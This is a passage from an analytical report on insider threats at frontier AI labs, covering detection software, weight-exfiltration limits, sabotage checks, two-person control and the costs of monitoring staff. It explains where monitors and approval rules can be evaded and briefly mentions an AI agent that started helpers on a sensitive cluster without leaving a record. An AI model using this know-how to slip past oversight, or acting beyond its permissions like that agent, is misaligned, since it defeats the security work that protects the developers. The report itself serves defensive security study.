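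Some warning signs are therefore better reasons to offer help than to investigate. If a manager talks to an engineer who has just lost a promotion, the conversation does no harm if the engineer was never going to sabotage anything, and it might prevent sabotage in the rare case that he was. Nobody has measured how often such help works, but it doesn't require identifying the one future saboteur among hundreds of disappointed people.

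#### People who are leaving

Checks also work better when they focus on periods of higher risk. Suppose 600 people leave the invented company each year, and three of its six thieves take material in their last month. The base rate among leavers is then 1 in 200, five times the rate for the whole staff. The same test would flag about two thieves and six innocent leavers, so 29 percent of those flagged would be guilty.

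A 2013 CERT technical note found that organisations can reduce the risk of theft by reviewing what departing insiders did in a fairly short period before leaving. Departures are also easy to record without judging anyone's character. In CERT's wider collection, Gardner and colleagues list dismissal and resignation as the most common stressors, in 375 and 245 incidents. They list disgruntlement in only 57, though the sources may often have omitted it.

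The case data may overstate the advantage of focusing on departing employees, because companies that look hardest at this group will find more thieves in it. Reviewing departing employees also can't catch someone who plans to stay, as a foreign agent might. These reviews are more useful for deciding when to search than for predicting theft, since an engineer may have copied the files before giving notice.

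### Nationality as a warning sign

Nationality is the most contentious indicator. The argument for using it is that foreign governments that want an American company's AI secrets will look first for employees whose loyalty they can appeal to or whose families they can threaten, so a company that ignores nationality loses useful information.

The case studies give the argument some support. In 12 of the 48 thefts that Moore and colleagues studied, the insider meant to benefit a foreign government or company, and the researchers concluded that loyalty to a native country had outweighed loyalty to the employer. Another CERT technical note found that such thefts cost the victim four times as much on average, so they may do a large share of the damage even if they are a minority. According to Secrecy News's account of PERSEREC's 2008 report, 65 percent of American spies were native born. The 35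 percent born abroad is well above naturalised citizens' share of the US population.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. When investigators watch one group more closely, they find more of its offenders, and the cases then seem to justify the extra attention. Spying for a foreign state is also only one of an AI developer's concerns. The other 36 thefts in CERT's sample weren't meant to benefit anyone abroad.

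Even if the difference is real, nationality is a very poor test when used alone. Suppose 1,000 of the invented company's 6,000 employees have ties to countries the company worries about, and three of the six offenders are among them. People in that group are then five times as likely to be offenders as everyone else. But if the company flags the whole group, it flags three offenders and 997 innocent people, so only 0.3 percent of those flagged are guilty. It also misses the other three offenders. Flagging by nationality catches more than 330 innocent people for each offender, compared with about 12 for the imaginary test above.

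A more careful proposal combines nationality with other evidence. If the company applied its original test only to those 1,000 employees, it would flag about two offenders and ten innocent people, and the share of flagged employees who were offenders would rise from 7 percent to 19 percent. But the company would miss more than half of its offenders. A foreign intelligence service that knew about the rule could also recruit someone outside the group. It would have reason to expect success, since Herbig's data show that people with many different motives have spied for foreign states, and that 60 percent of those who began after 1990 volunteered.

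A rule based on foreign birth would be particularly awkward for frontier AI developers. So many of their researchers are immigrants that it could flag most of the people whose work the company is trying to protect. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) argues that the US government should choose measures against espionage whose benefits outweigh their costs. By that standard, a company would have to weigh any thefts the rule prevented against the researchers the company lost or never hired because of it.

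Nationality is more useful once there is specific evidence against someone. Messages with Saudi officials would have been a poor reason to pick Abdulrahman Alfozan out of thousands of OpenAI employees. Once other evidence linked him to the hidden recorder, investigators could reasonably ask about those messages.

#### Legal limits

The law also restricts what a company may do with this information. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating by national origin. Immigration law forbids most employers from rejecting or dismissing citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The law makes exceptions for certain security requirements that the government imposes, but not for a company's own suspicion of a country.

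US export rules can require a company to consider nationality when it grants access to certain controlled technology. Sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's country, so the company may need a licence first. This does not entitle the company to treat the person as a likely thief.

For staff in the European Union, data protection law also requires companies to process personal data fairly. Gardner and colleagues take this to mean that analysts' biases should not affect how an insider risk program uses the data. A company can reduce the legal risk by asking everyone with access to model weights the same questions about foreign officials, outside job offers and pressure on relatives. These questions would also cover an American-born engineer with a secret consulting contract, whom a search by nationality would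 miss.

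## Can theft, leaks and sabotage be caught or blocked in progress?

An employee who starts copying files creates evidence that a personality test could not have provided. Software might detect the copying in time for someone to step in, and some controls can prevent it. How well these measures work depends mostly on whether the insider wants to take model weights, take research secrets, or do damage.

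### How software reaches an alert

Data-loss prevention software checks what happens to sensitive files, and it relies on labels to identify them. The system in *AI-Driven IRM* (2025) scans files for health records, payment details and other regulated data. An AI developer would need its own categories, such as training code or unpublished results. If an engineer attaches a file labelled as training code to a message addressed outside the company, a program on her laptop compares the label, the action and the destination with a list of rules. It may block the message, ask her for a reason, or let it go and alert an analyst. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels, and at the fourth they want the operating system itself to enforce such rules and to track sensitive data as it moves between files.

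*Insight-LLM* (2025) describes rules as precise for known threats but slow to adapt to new ones. Behaviour analytics is meant to catch some of the new ones, but the result depends on what a person's activity is compared with. If an engineer normally copies 20 files a day and today copies 400, that looks alarming compared with her own history, but not compared with the activity of a team that is moving to new servers this week.

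Even normal activity can be hard for detection software to learn. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) points out that activity logs consist of long stretches of inactivity broken by short bursts of work. Software that learns to reproduce normal logs may mostly learn to reproduce the inactivity.

Many systems look for unusual volumes of activity. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Facade* that this catches only large thefts, often after the fact, and misses the theft of a single valuable document. They describe a system, also called Facade, that Google has used since 2018. It instead estimates whether a particular person would normally open a particular document.

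Facade describes the person by their role and the colleagues they work with, such as those who attend the same meetings or review the same code. It describes the document by who has opened it before. Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers and are trained to make the two lists close when the access is normal. The distance between the lists is the suspicion score.

Google has too few known thieves to train such a system on, so Facade learns from ordinary records and artificial mismatches. If Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a sales forecast, the training program invents two more events, in which Alice opened the forecast and Bob opened the chip design. The networks learn to tell the real events from the invented ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this ranks events by the ratio

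**P(person and document) / (P(person) × P(document))**

Events with lower ratios are more suspicious. Suppose a chip design accounts for 1 in 1,000 of all document openings at the company. It accounts for 1 in 50 openings by chip designers, a ratio of 20, but only 1 in 100,000 openings by sales staff, a ratio of 0.01. An event is therefore not suspicious merely because the document is rarely opened or the employee has an unusual job.

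Facade also discards an event if several people with similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time, because a shared project probably explains it. It then groups each person's remaining events so an analyst can judge them together.

### High scores on an invented company

Most researchers can't get a real company's logs, so many use the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset. It contains computer-generated logins, emails, file records and web visits for an imaginary organisation, along with some simulated attacks.

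Scores on this dataset can be very high. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to read log entries and vote on which are malicious, giving more weight to models that have done well on the task. On two versions of the dataset, it caught 98.7 and 99.3 percent of the malicious logs and wrongly flagged 2.2 and 1.9 percent of the innocent ones. On the older version, 93 percent of the logs it flagged were malicious.

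That last figure depends on how Li and colleagues built the test. Malicious logs are rare in the CERT data, so they followed earlier studies and kept fewer than 20,000 innocent logs. Their results imply that about a quarter of the remaining logs in the older version of the data were malicious. If the true share were 1 in 10,000 and the error rates stayed the same, less than half a percent of the flagged logs would be malicious, for the same reason that a good screening test mostly flags innocent employees.

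The voting may not have helped either. On each version, the system's reported scores exactly match those of the best single model, which was a different model each time. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, was given the same instructions and wrongly flagged 64 percent of innocent logs in the older version. A company without a large set of known attacks would struggle to tell which model to trust.

The innocent behaviour in the CERT dataset is also too regular. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that random sampling can't reproduce the variety they see in a large company, so tests on the dataset probably understate false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the dataset has no chat threads or descriptions of code changes, where much of an AI developer's research discussion takes place.

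*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports cutting false alarms from 79.72 to 6.32 a day on the CERT dataset, which is synthetic, although the paper calls it a real enterprise dataset. The improvement is real within the simulation, but a company can't infer from it that it would see only six false alarms a day.

### Staged thieves in real companies

DARPA, the US military research agency, ran a better test. Its ADAMS program obtained computer records from an unnamed company with about 5,500 staff. Monitoring software had recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, emails, file copies and print jobs. A team led by CERT wrote scenarios based on real insider cases and inserted invented records of misconduct into the data of suitable employees. Researchers building a detection system called PRODIGAL then had to find the invented misconduct, and saw the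 answers only after submitting their results.

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reported the first results from PRODIGAL, a system for detecting insider threats. In the main staged scenario, three colleagues plotted to steal intellectual property and start their own company. PRODIGAL ranked user-days, each covering one person's activity on one day. In September 2012, 98 of more than 100,000 user-days contained staged activity.

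One general-purpose detector had an accuracy index of 0.970, on the same kind of scale as the polygraph results, meaning that a randomly chosen staged day had a 97 percent chance of ranking above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A second detector, designed for plots with a leader who recruits others, scored only 0.806, but an analyst with limited time would have preferred it.

| User-days the analyst reviews | Staged days found, general detector (0.970) | Staged days found, plot detector (0.806) |
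|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 2 | 9 |
| Top 100 | 2 | 12 |
| Top 500 | 3 | 43 |
| Top 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| Top 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

One analyst would need about 31 weeks to review 5,000 days at 15 minutes each. Even with an index of 0.970, most of the staged activity can rank too low on the list for anyone to review it.

The plot detector did well because its designers had guessed roughly the right kind of plot, which they could not count on doing. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (2014), Young, Memory and colleagues found that different detectors did best in different months, so they combined the rankings of many. The combined ranking performed nearly as well as the best single detector, which a company could not have picked in advance.

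*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) extended the test to 16 months and 54 staged cases. The combined ranking had an average index of 0.85, ranging from 0.75 to 0.93 by month, and did better than the specialised detectors in most cases. In two of the three cases of staged theft involving screenshots, the detector designed for intellectual property theft did no better than guessing, while the combined ranking scored 0.81 and 0.93.

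One good lead can reveal the rest of a plot, so an analyst doesn't need to find every suspicious day. In October 2012, two trios staged thefts, and each left about 500 suspicious records among the month's millions. The best detector ranked one trio's first suspicious day 17th and the other's 13th, out of about 150,000. This is the most encouraging result from the program, though Goldberg and colleagues chose that detector after seeing the answers.

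The PRODIGAL team could not measure the true rate of false alarms because they didn't know whether any of the company's real employees were stealing. PRODIGAL could also take about 20 days to process a month of records, so a theft at the start of a month might not have appeared in the rankings for seven weeks. The team set up a weekly version for security staff to try, and computers are now much faster.

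#### Google's test of Facade

Google's test used 15 employees rather than invented records. For two weeks, they used their own accounts to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They chose their own methods and could work together. Investigators later identified 980 events as part of the exercise, 325 of them aimed at AI research, in an environment that produces about 10 billion events a year.

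Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade could identify malicious insiders while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01 percent of employees a day. For single events, the false-positive rate was as low as 0.0003 percent. They accept that such a strict threshold misses more insiders, because a looser one would produce more alerts than analysts could read.

This is strong evidence that software can detect snooping, but weaker evidence that it can detect theft. The volunteers took no data out of the company, and they followed instructions to go outside their own area, whereas most thieves in the CERT study took material from within theirs. An engineer opening her own project's training code looks much the same whether she plans to improve it or take it to a competitor.

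Google was already using Facade when Linwei Ding began uploading files, but his work gave him a reason to open them, so his access may have looked normal. Whether Facade flagged him does not appear to be public.

### How many alerts analysts can read

If software scores each of the invented AI developer's 6,000 employees on 250 working days a year, it produces 1.5 million scores. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, 1,500 of those are false alerts, or six per working day. If each alert takes an hour to check and an analyst can spend six hours a day on them, checking the false alerts would take one analyst.

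| Daily false-positive rate | False alerts a day | False alerts a year | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 15,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1,500 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.6 | 150 | 0.1 |

A large AI developer can afford ten analysts, but keeping them attentive is harder. If real thieves cause five alerts a year, then at the 0.1 percent false-positive rate an analyst will see about 300 false alerts for every real one. Kantchelian and colleagues warn that analysts given too many alerts will start to ignore them, and that published detection systems often have false-positive rates above 1 percent.

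Decoys might provide clearer evidence. A company can plant a file that nobody needs for their job, such as the fake model weights in Anthropic's 2024 plan, and watch who opens it. Someone might open it once out of curiosity, so the company could wait for several visits before accusing anyone. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models this choice mathematically. If the number of decoys and the monitoring period are fixed, requiring more evidence reduces false accusations. But that advantage can disappear if the company adds decoys or monitors for longer to keep catching the same share of thieves. The best threshold depends on how the company weighs missing an insider threat against falsely accusing an employee, which is a question for its managers as well as its security team.

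### AI models that watch, and agents that look suspicious

Language models can read far more logs than analysts can. At the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, Li and colleagues estimated from past logs that RedChronos, a log-review system that uses language models, reduces manual review by about 90 percent. They didn't report how many real insiders it caught. The reduction alone is weak evidence of security, because a system that dismissed every log would eliminate manual review.

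For the more serious threats, RedChronos can also cut off an employee's access to the internal network before passing the case to a person. That might stop a transfer in minutes, but a false positive could lock an innocent engineer out in the middle of a training run.

AI could also help find leakers. A model with access to internal documents could compare them with a news story, identify the likely source document and list everyone who had opened it. This would narrow the search, but if 200 people opened a memo and one leaked it, the list would include 199 innocent people. In the best-documented case at a frontier developer, OpenAI used its models to help trace a physical object, the conference-room recorder.

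*Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection* (2025) tests a more speculative approach, which uses language models to look for signs of insider threat in reviews that employees post on job sites. The test data included both human-written and AI-written reviews. A bitter review may reveal a grievance, but it is not evidence that the writer has taken anything.

AI agents make behaviour analytics harder because they often work under an employee's account. An engineer might ask several agents to study a codebase overnight, and by morning her account has opened 5,000 files. A few years ago that pattern would have been good evidence of theft. If the company relaxes its detection rules to allow for agents, it will also miss some people who copy files on that scale.

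*ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Analysts judged 34 percent of the sessions it sent them to be real problems, most often an exposed password or key. Another 17 percent were correct detections of harmless activity, mainly by the company's own security testers. The other 49 percent were false positives, largely from agents handling a lot of material at once, such as when analysing a large codebase. AI developers routinely do this kind of work, so their share of false positives could be higher.

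A company can make agents easier to monitor by giving each one its own identity and fewer permissions than the employee has, and by recording the instructions it received. An analyst could then tell whether the engineer or her agent opened the files and, if it was the agent, whether she had told it to. The agent at Anthropic that started helpers on a sensitive cluster, mentioned earlier, left no such record.

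Agents can also weaken compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access might show an employee research from a compartment they aren't allowed to enter. The assistant therefore needs to check the permissions of the person asking, as well as its own.

### Why weights are easier to protect than research secrets

A slow connection gives a company far more time to notice the copying of model weights than the copying of smaller files.

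| What leaves the company | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| One-page research note | 3 kilobytes | Almost instant | Almost instant |

A limit on outgoing data helps only if someone notices the transfer. A 44-hour copy that starts at six on Friday evening finishes on Sunday afternoon, before most analysts return to work. At one megabit a second, a thief could copy about 9 percent of the file in 17 days, the reported time to discovery at xAI, and could make three complete copies in the 19 months that Google took to discover Ding's first uploads.

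The limit also has to leave enough capacity for customers. One megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words of text each second, which is too little for a service with millions of users, so a developer has to set the limit higher than would be ideal for preventing theft. RAND recommends starting work on physical bandwidth limits between the systems that hold weights and the outside world. Nobody can raise a limit built into the hardware by changing a setting.

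RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while using it. This can prevent even the machine's administrator from reading the weights directly. RAND found strong support for it among industry experts, but considered it harder to introduce than its other urgent recommendations.

Neither measure helps much with research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that most modern language models use. Google published it, but if it had been secret, someone could have learned the main idea from an overheard phone call. A company's most valuable secrets aren't necessarily its largest files or the hardest to steal.

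Stolen weights give the thief a model to run, whereas a stolen method may improve every model the thief trains afterwards. To use the method, the thief needs chips, data and capable engineers, or a buyer who has them. A small criminal group might therefore do more harm with stolen weights, while a well-funded competitor might gain more from the method.

Companies can still make written secrets harder to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, from their third level up, marking and tracking sensitive documents, controlling copying and screenshots, and banning USB drives and personal devices from AI research. At the fourth level they add "canary traps", which put deliberate misinformation into sensitive material. If a false detail unique to one person's copy appears outside the company, investigators know whose copy to examine. This happens only after the secret has leaked, but the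 trap may deter future leakers.

Software on a company laptop cannot detect a careless conversation, but delaying a leak may be enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give a company an advantage for only weeks before others discover them or something better replaces them. The strictest controls therefore make most sense for the few secrets likely to stay valuable for years.

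### Telling sabotage from a bug

RAND's two reports concentrate on theft, so they are much less useful against sabotage. PRODIGAL's results suggest that monitoring computer use is a weak way to detect sabotage. Goldberg and colleagues built a saboteur detector that looked for technical staff with unusual file access and odd communication patterns. Its median accuracy index was 0.57, barely better than chance, on the seven staged cases they matched it to. The combined ranking scored between 0.72 and 0.98 on the same cases, but it didn't check whether anyone's code was harmful.

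AI developers can look for sabotage in the work itself. In a code review, a second engineer reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. She might notice that a new line discards part of the training data. But reviewers usually look for honest mistakes, and a harmful change can have a plausible purpose. She would also have to predict how the change will affect a training run that may not start for weeks. Changes can also bypass review, as when someone altered Grok's instructions at xAI in May 2025.

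When an engineer signs a code change, their computer uses a secret key to produce a signature that fits only that exact change. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the change came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. Investigators can use this to detect tampering after approval and to find out whose key signed the change. The check doesn't show whether the change is harmful, because a saboteur can sign harmful code too.

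A reproducible build, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at their fourth level, checks the next step, turning source code into a program. Two separate computers build the program from the same source code, and the results must match exactly. If they differ, something may have interfered with one of the computers. The comparison can't detect source code that was already harmful, because both computers will produce the same harmful program.

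#### What repeated runs can reveal

Repeating a training run has a similar limit. A second run with the sabotaged code will probably go wrong in the same way, so engineers need to compare it with a run that uses code they trust. Even then, runs without sabotage differ slightly because of random choices in training and small differences in how the chips combine their results.

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many runs such a comparison needs. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of σ, and sabotage lowers the average score by δ, the number of runs needed for each version is about

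**n = 16 × (σ / δ)²**

Suppose engineers check for sabotage by training two versions of a model several times each and comparing their test scores, which vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. If sabotage lowers the score by one point, four runs of each version should give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If it lowers the score by 0.3 points, engineers need about 44 runs of each version to achieve the same rates. A developer can afford that for small experimental models but not for a frontier model whose training costs tens of millions of dollars. Tests on small models may also miss a problem that appears only at full size.

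Once engineers know that results have become worse, they can search for the responsible change by testing the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, then repeating this on the half that contains the drop. Ten rounds are enough to search about 1,000 changes. The signature on the responsible change then identifies the account that signed it. But an honest mistake would leave the same trail, so investigators need other evidence of intent, such as repeated harmful changes or an attempt to hide them.

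A test of average performance can miss sabotage that makes a model behave badly only in rare circumstances. If someone tampered with a safety test, repeating it would repeat the false result. It would be better for a separate team to write and run its own test on a copy of the model whose origin the team can verify.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest mandatory holidays and job rotation, so that someone else temporarily takes over the work. The replacement may find an unexplained script, or notice that a recurring failure stopped when the usual operator left. This costs little and doesn't require anyone to suspect a colleague, though it could take months to reveal anything.

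### How much a second person adds

Two-person control can block an act that software would only detect. It works best when the act is rare, easy to understand and impossible to complete without approval. Copying a whole set of model weights to another building fits this description well, but changing training code fits less well because engineers do it constantly and a reviewer may not foresee the effects.

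#### Collusion

The rule relies on the assumption that two people are harder to corrupt than one. Facade relies on the same assumption when it discards events that several similar employees share. That is usually reasonable, but many of the thefts in the CERT study were group plots.

Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights protects better if the system picks the approver at random than if the requester does. Suppose 20 people can approve access, and two of them are a thief and an accomplice. If the thief can choose, the accomplice approves the request and the rule provides no protection. If the system chooses at random from the other 19, the accomplice gets the request only about 5 percent of the time. Otherwise it goes to an honest colleague, who might refuse it and report it. Choosing an approver from a different team would also help, if that person knows enough to judge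 the request.

#### Routine approval

If those 20 people each made five requests per working day, they would make 25,000 a year. Each person would review about 1,250, probably all of them legitimate. After months, an approver may start to approve requests without reading them. Two-person control would then still stop someone who can't get any approval, such as a hacker who has one stolen account and can't submit a normal-looking request, but it would do little to stop a trusted colleague.

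Companies can reduce the number of access requests by building tools that handle common tasks without exposing the weights. They can also send occasional test requests that an attentive approver should refuse. If approvers accept eight out of ten, the company knows that they mostly don't enforce its approval rule.

An engineer who is approved to do one task can use that access to do something else. For example, she may have permission to fix a storage fault for an hour, with nobody watching what she opens. The system can limit her to the commands the repair needs, or a second person can watch her throughout. Having someone watch doubles the staff time, so it makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

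#### Administrators

If one administrator of the software that enforces the rule can change the list of approvers, turn off the check or delete the logs, the company has moved its trust from many engineers to that administrator. It therefore also needs to require a second person's approval for changes to the software, and to keep a copy of the logs that the administrator can't alter.

Cryptography can make the rule harder to switch off. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' third level includes multiparty threshold cryptography, which divides a secret key among several people. For example, a company might give shares to five people and require any three to unlock the weights. An administrator can't change a setting to unlock them alone, because no one has the whole key. Requiring all five shares would risk locking everyone out if one were lost, while requiring only two would let a pair of colleagues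 collude.

Emergencies make any such rule harder to follow. When a model used by millions of people fails at three in the morning, the company may not want to wait for a second engineer to wake up. Many organisations therefore keep an emergency override. Using it should immediately alert several people, who review what happened the next day, because otherwise one person could use the override to act alone.

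Two-person control can protect research secrets only while someone is accessing them. A second person in the room makes it harder to photograph or copy a document unseen, but afterwards both people know what it contained, and either could disclose it when the other isn't there.

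## What monitoring and secrecy cost staff and research

Almost everyone an insider risk program monitors is innocent, yet the program logs their work, keeps them out of some projects and makes them wait for approvals. If these measures drive good researchers away, the program can do more damage than the thefts it prevents. No published study appears to measure these effects at a frontier AI developer, so the evidence comes mostly from call centres, experiments with students, government laboratories and a wartime weapons project.

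### How employees react to electronic monitoring

The best overall estimates come from two meta-analyses, which combine results from many earlier studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covered 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covered 70 samples from 63 studies. The table shows correlations between being monitored and each outcome, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

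| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (2020 version) | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Rule-breaking | Not listed | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

The first column comes from an early version of the analysis. The final version, published in 2022, covered more than 23,000 people. It found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and more stress under every type of monitoring, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

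These effects are small. If a company monitored 200 of its 400 employees, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that roughly 111 monitored employees were in the more stressed half of the staff, compared with 89 unmonitored employees. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect matters when it lasts for hours a day over many years. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, suggests that the averages may be small because monitoring has opposing effects that partly cancel out.

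It is also unclear how much of the stress comes from monitoring itself. In the 13 laboratory samples that Siegel and colleagues found, the correlation between monitoring and stress was zero. In the 21 samples from real workplaces it was 0.16, but hardly any of those studies assigned monitoring at random. Repetitive, tightly controlled work is the easiest to monitor and may be stressful anyway. On the other hand, the laboratory studies may miss some of the stress, because a student watched for an hour has no job to lose.

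Software that gave employees feedback on their work was associated with much more stress (0.27) than software that did not (−0.02). This could be good news for AI developers, because security software usually runs silently and sets no targets. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the gap may only reflect where the studies took place.

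Few of the people in these studies resemble AI researchers. Many were students or clerical workers, and the participants' average age was under 29. Half the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and most were about software that checks how hard people work. An AI researcher might mind a log of file transfers less than a call-centre worker minds having toilet breaks counted, or might mind it more because researchers have many other employers to choose from.

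### Do monitored people break more rules?

The most awkward result for insider risk programs, which are supposed to reduce misconduct, is that monitoring correlates with more rule-breaking. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, damaging property and stealing office equipment. The survey could not show whether the monitoring or the rule-breaking came first, since a company with a theft problem has more reason to install monitoring.

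The team therefore ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The people who believed they were under surveillance cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of surveillance was responsible for what they did. If someone else is checking, an employee may feel that whatever the system allows must be acceptable. An engineer might copy a file to a personal account, for example, assuming that security would have blocked it if it mattered.

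The experiment makes it more plausible that monitoring can cause misconduct, but cheating on a task set by a researcher is very different from stealing model weights, and the participants risked little if someone caught them. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can work where a specific kind of misconduct brings a quick response, as when shop workers know they will be fired if a camera records them stealing.

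*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a much larger study, found that kind of deterrence in about two years of data from 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag theft by waiters. The supplier's travel schedule determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants before and after installation with others that were still waiting. Identifiable theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7 percent, which suggests that the software also prevented thefts it could not identify, or that waiters worked harder.

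Most of the improvement came from waiters who stayed and changed their behaviour. Known thieves were also more likely to leave, apparently by choice. Pierce and colleagues think that waiters who could no longer steal tried to earn more in tips instead.

The restaurant study has a stronger design than the surveys, and it measured real theft. But waiters stole small sums repeatedly, so each of them could learn that the software worked, and they could try to earn more tips instead of stealing. An engineer who plans to copy one set of files before leaving for a competitor has no similar chance to learn and no tips to earn.

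The meta-analysis is consistent with both findings. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking averages 0.09 and varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it follows a bell curve, monitoring would go with *less* rule-breaking in almost three settings out of ten. In field research on call centres, Bhave (2014, *The Invisible Eye*) found no significant link between monitoring and rule-breaking, and staff whose supervisors used monitoring more frequently performed better.

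The evidence from companies most similar to AI developers is weaker. Santos and Esteves surveyed 248 employees of information technology companies and found that those who perceived more surveillance reported more counterproductive behaviour, mostly when they also resented being watched. This too is only a correlation, and counterproductive behaviour includes much that would not concern a security team. None of these studies measured the theft of research secrets.

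### What makes monitoring less harmful

Employees feel better about monitoring when employers are open about it, but openness does less to reduce their stress. Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively, but every purpose of monitoring they could examine was associated with more stress. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70 percent. Employees who accept monitoring do not necessarily behave better under it, and Siegel and colleagues had too few studies to tell whether the stated purpose made any difference.

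How an employer uses the data seems to matter more than how it explains the monitoring. Equitable Growth (2024) reported that monitoring meant to protect workers or help them improve did not appear to be linked to worse health and well-being, whereas monitoring used to discipline them or discourage them from speaking up did. A security program does not fit neatly into either category, because it protects the company and can also get someone fired.

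Staff reactions to monitoring also depend on who sees the data. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) describes a study in which 886 people read about imaginary workplaces. They expected more invasion of privacy and more anxiety about evaluation when managers could see the results. This supports keeping an investigation within a small core team, as the Carnegie Mellon handbook recommends for other reasons. A manager who can look up when a researcher logged in on Sunday could use the security log to judge her performance.

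Experiments support treating monitored staff fairly. Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the promised cash. Monitored people who felt fairly treated cheated less. A study of Upwork freelancers, described by Scientific American, found a similar effect. Top performers' output fell by nearly 20 percent when they were allowed to switch off monitoring without being told why, but did not fall when they learned that this was a reward for good work.

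A frontier developer could tell its staff what kinds of activity it logs, how long it keeps the records, and who may open them and why. It would have to keep the exact alert thresholds secret. It could also avoid monitoring personal phones and private messages unless it had specific evidence against someone. Such limits might cause the program to miss some cases, since a spy is likely to use a personal phone.

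Explaining why a company monitors its staff may do little to reassure potential applicants. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes research in which potential applicants were less willing to accept a job at a company with heavy monitoring and thought the company less ethical. The usual justifications did not improve their opinion of its ethics.

### Polygraphs at the nuclear weapons laboratories

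American weapons laboratories are a closer comparison because they also employ scientists who could work elsewhere. In 1999, amid fears that China had obtained nuclear weapon designs, the Los Alamos laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born physicist. Prosecutors later charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear information, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

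Congress had meanwhile ordered the Energy Department to give polygraph tests to staff in its most sensitive programs. Many scientists objected, partly because they doubted the science behind the tests. Their doubts were justified, since such tests wrongly flag many loyal employees. In 2000 a panel led by Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, told the House intelligence committee that the department had failed to win acceptance for the tests at the laboratories.

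The clearest official account of low morale concerns Los Alamos, where two computer drives with nuclear weapons data went missing that same year and turned up behind a photocopier. Former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton reviewed the incident for the Energy Department. They considered its devastating effect on the laboratory's morale and productivity more worrying than any other known consequence. FBI agents had questioned staff and given some of them polygraph tests, and employees feared that an honest mistake could lead to prosecution.

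Recruitment suffered too, by some accounts. The New York Times reported in July 2000 that Asian and Asian American scientists were avoiding jobs at the laboratories because they expected harassment and blocked careers. Some Asian American academic groups had called for a boycott. In its 2003 report, the National Research Council warned that the government could lose skilled people through polygraph screening because some would wrongly fail and others would leave or never apply.

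These accounts are credible, but they do not isolate the polygraph's effect. Lee's prosecution, the missing drives, hostile politicians and new security rules all affected the same people within two years. No one compared the laboratories with similar ones that had no testing. The Energy Department acted on the complaints to some extent, telling Congress in September 2003 that it planned to reduce mandatory screening from more than 20,000 positions to about 4,500.

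### Chinese-American scientists after the China Initiative

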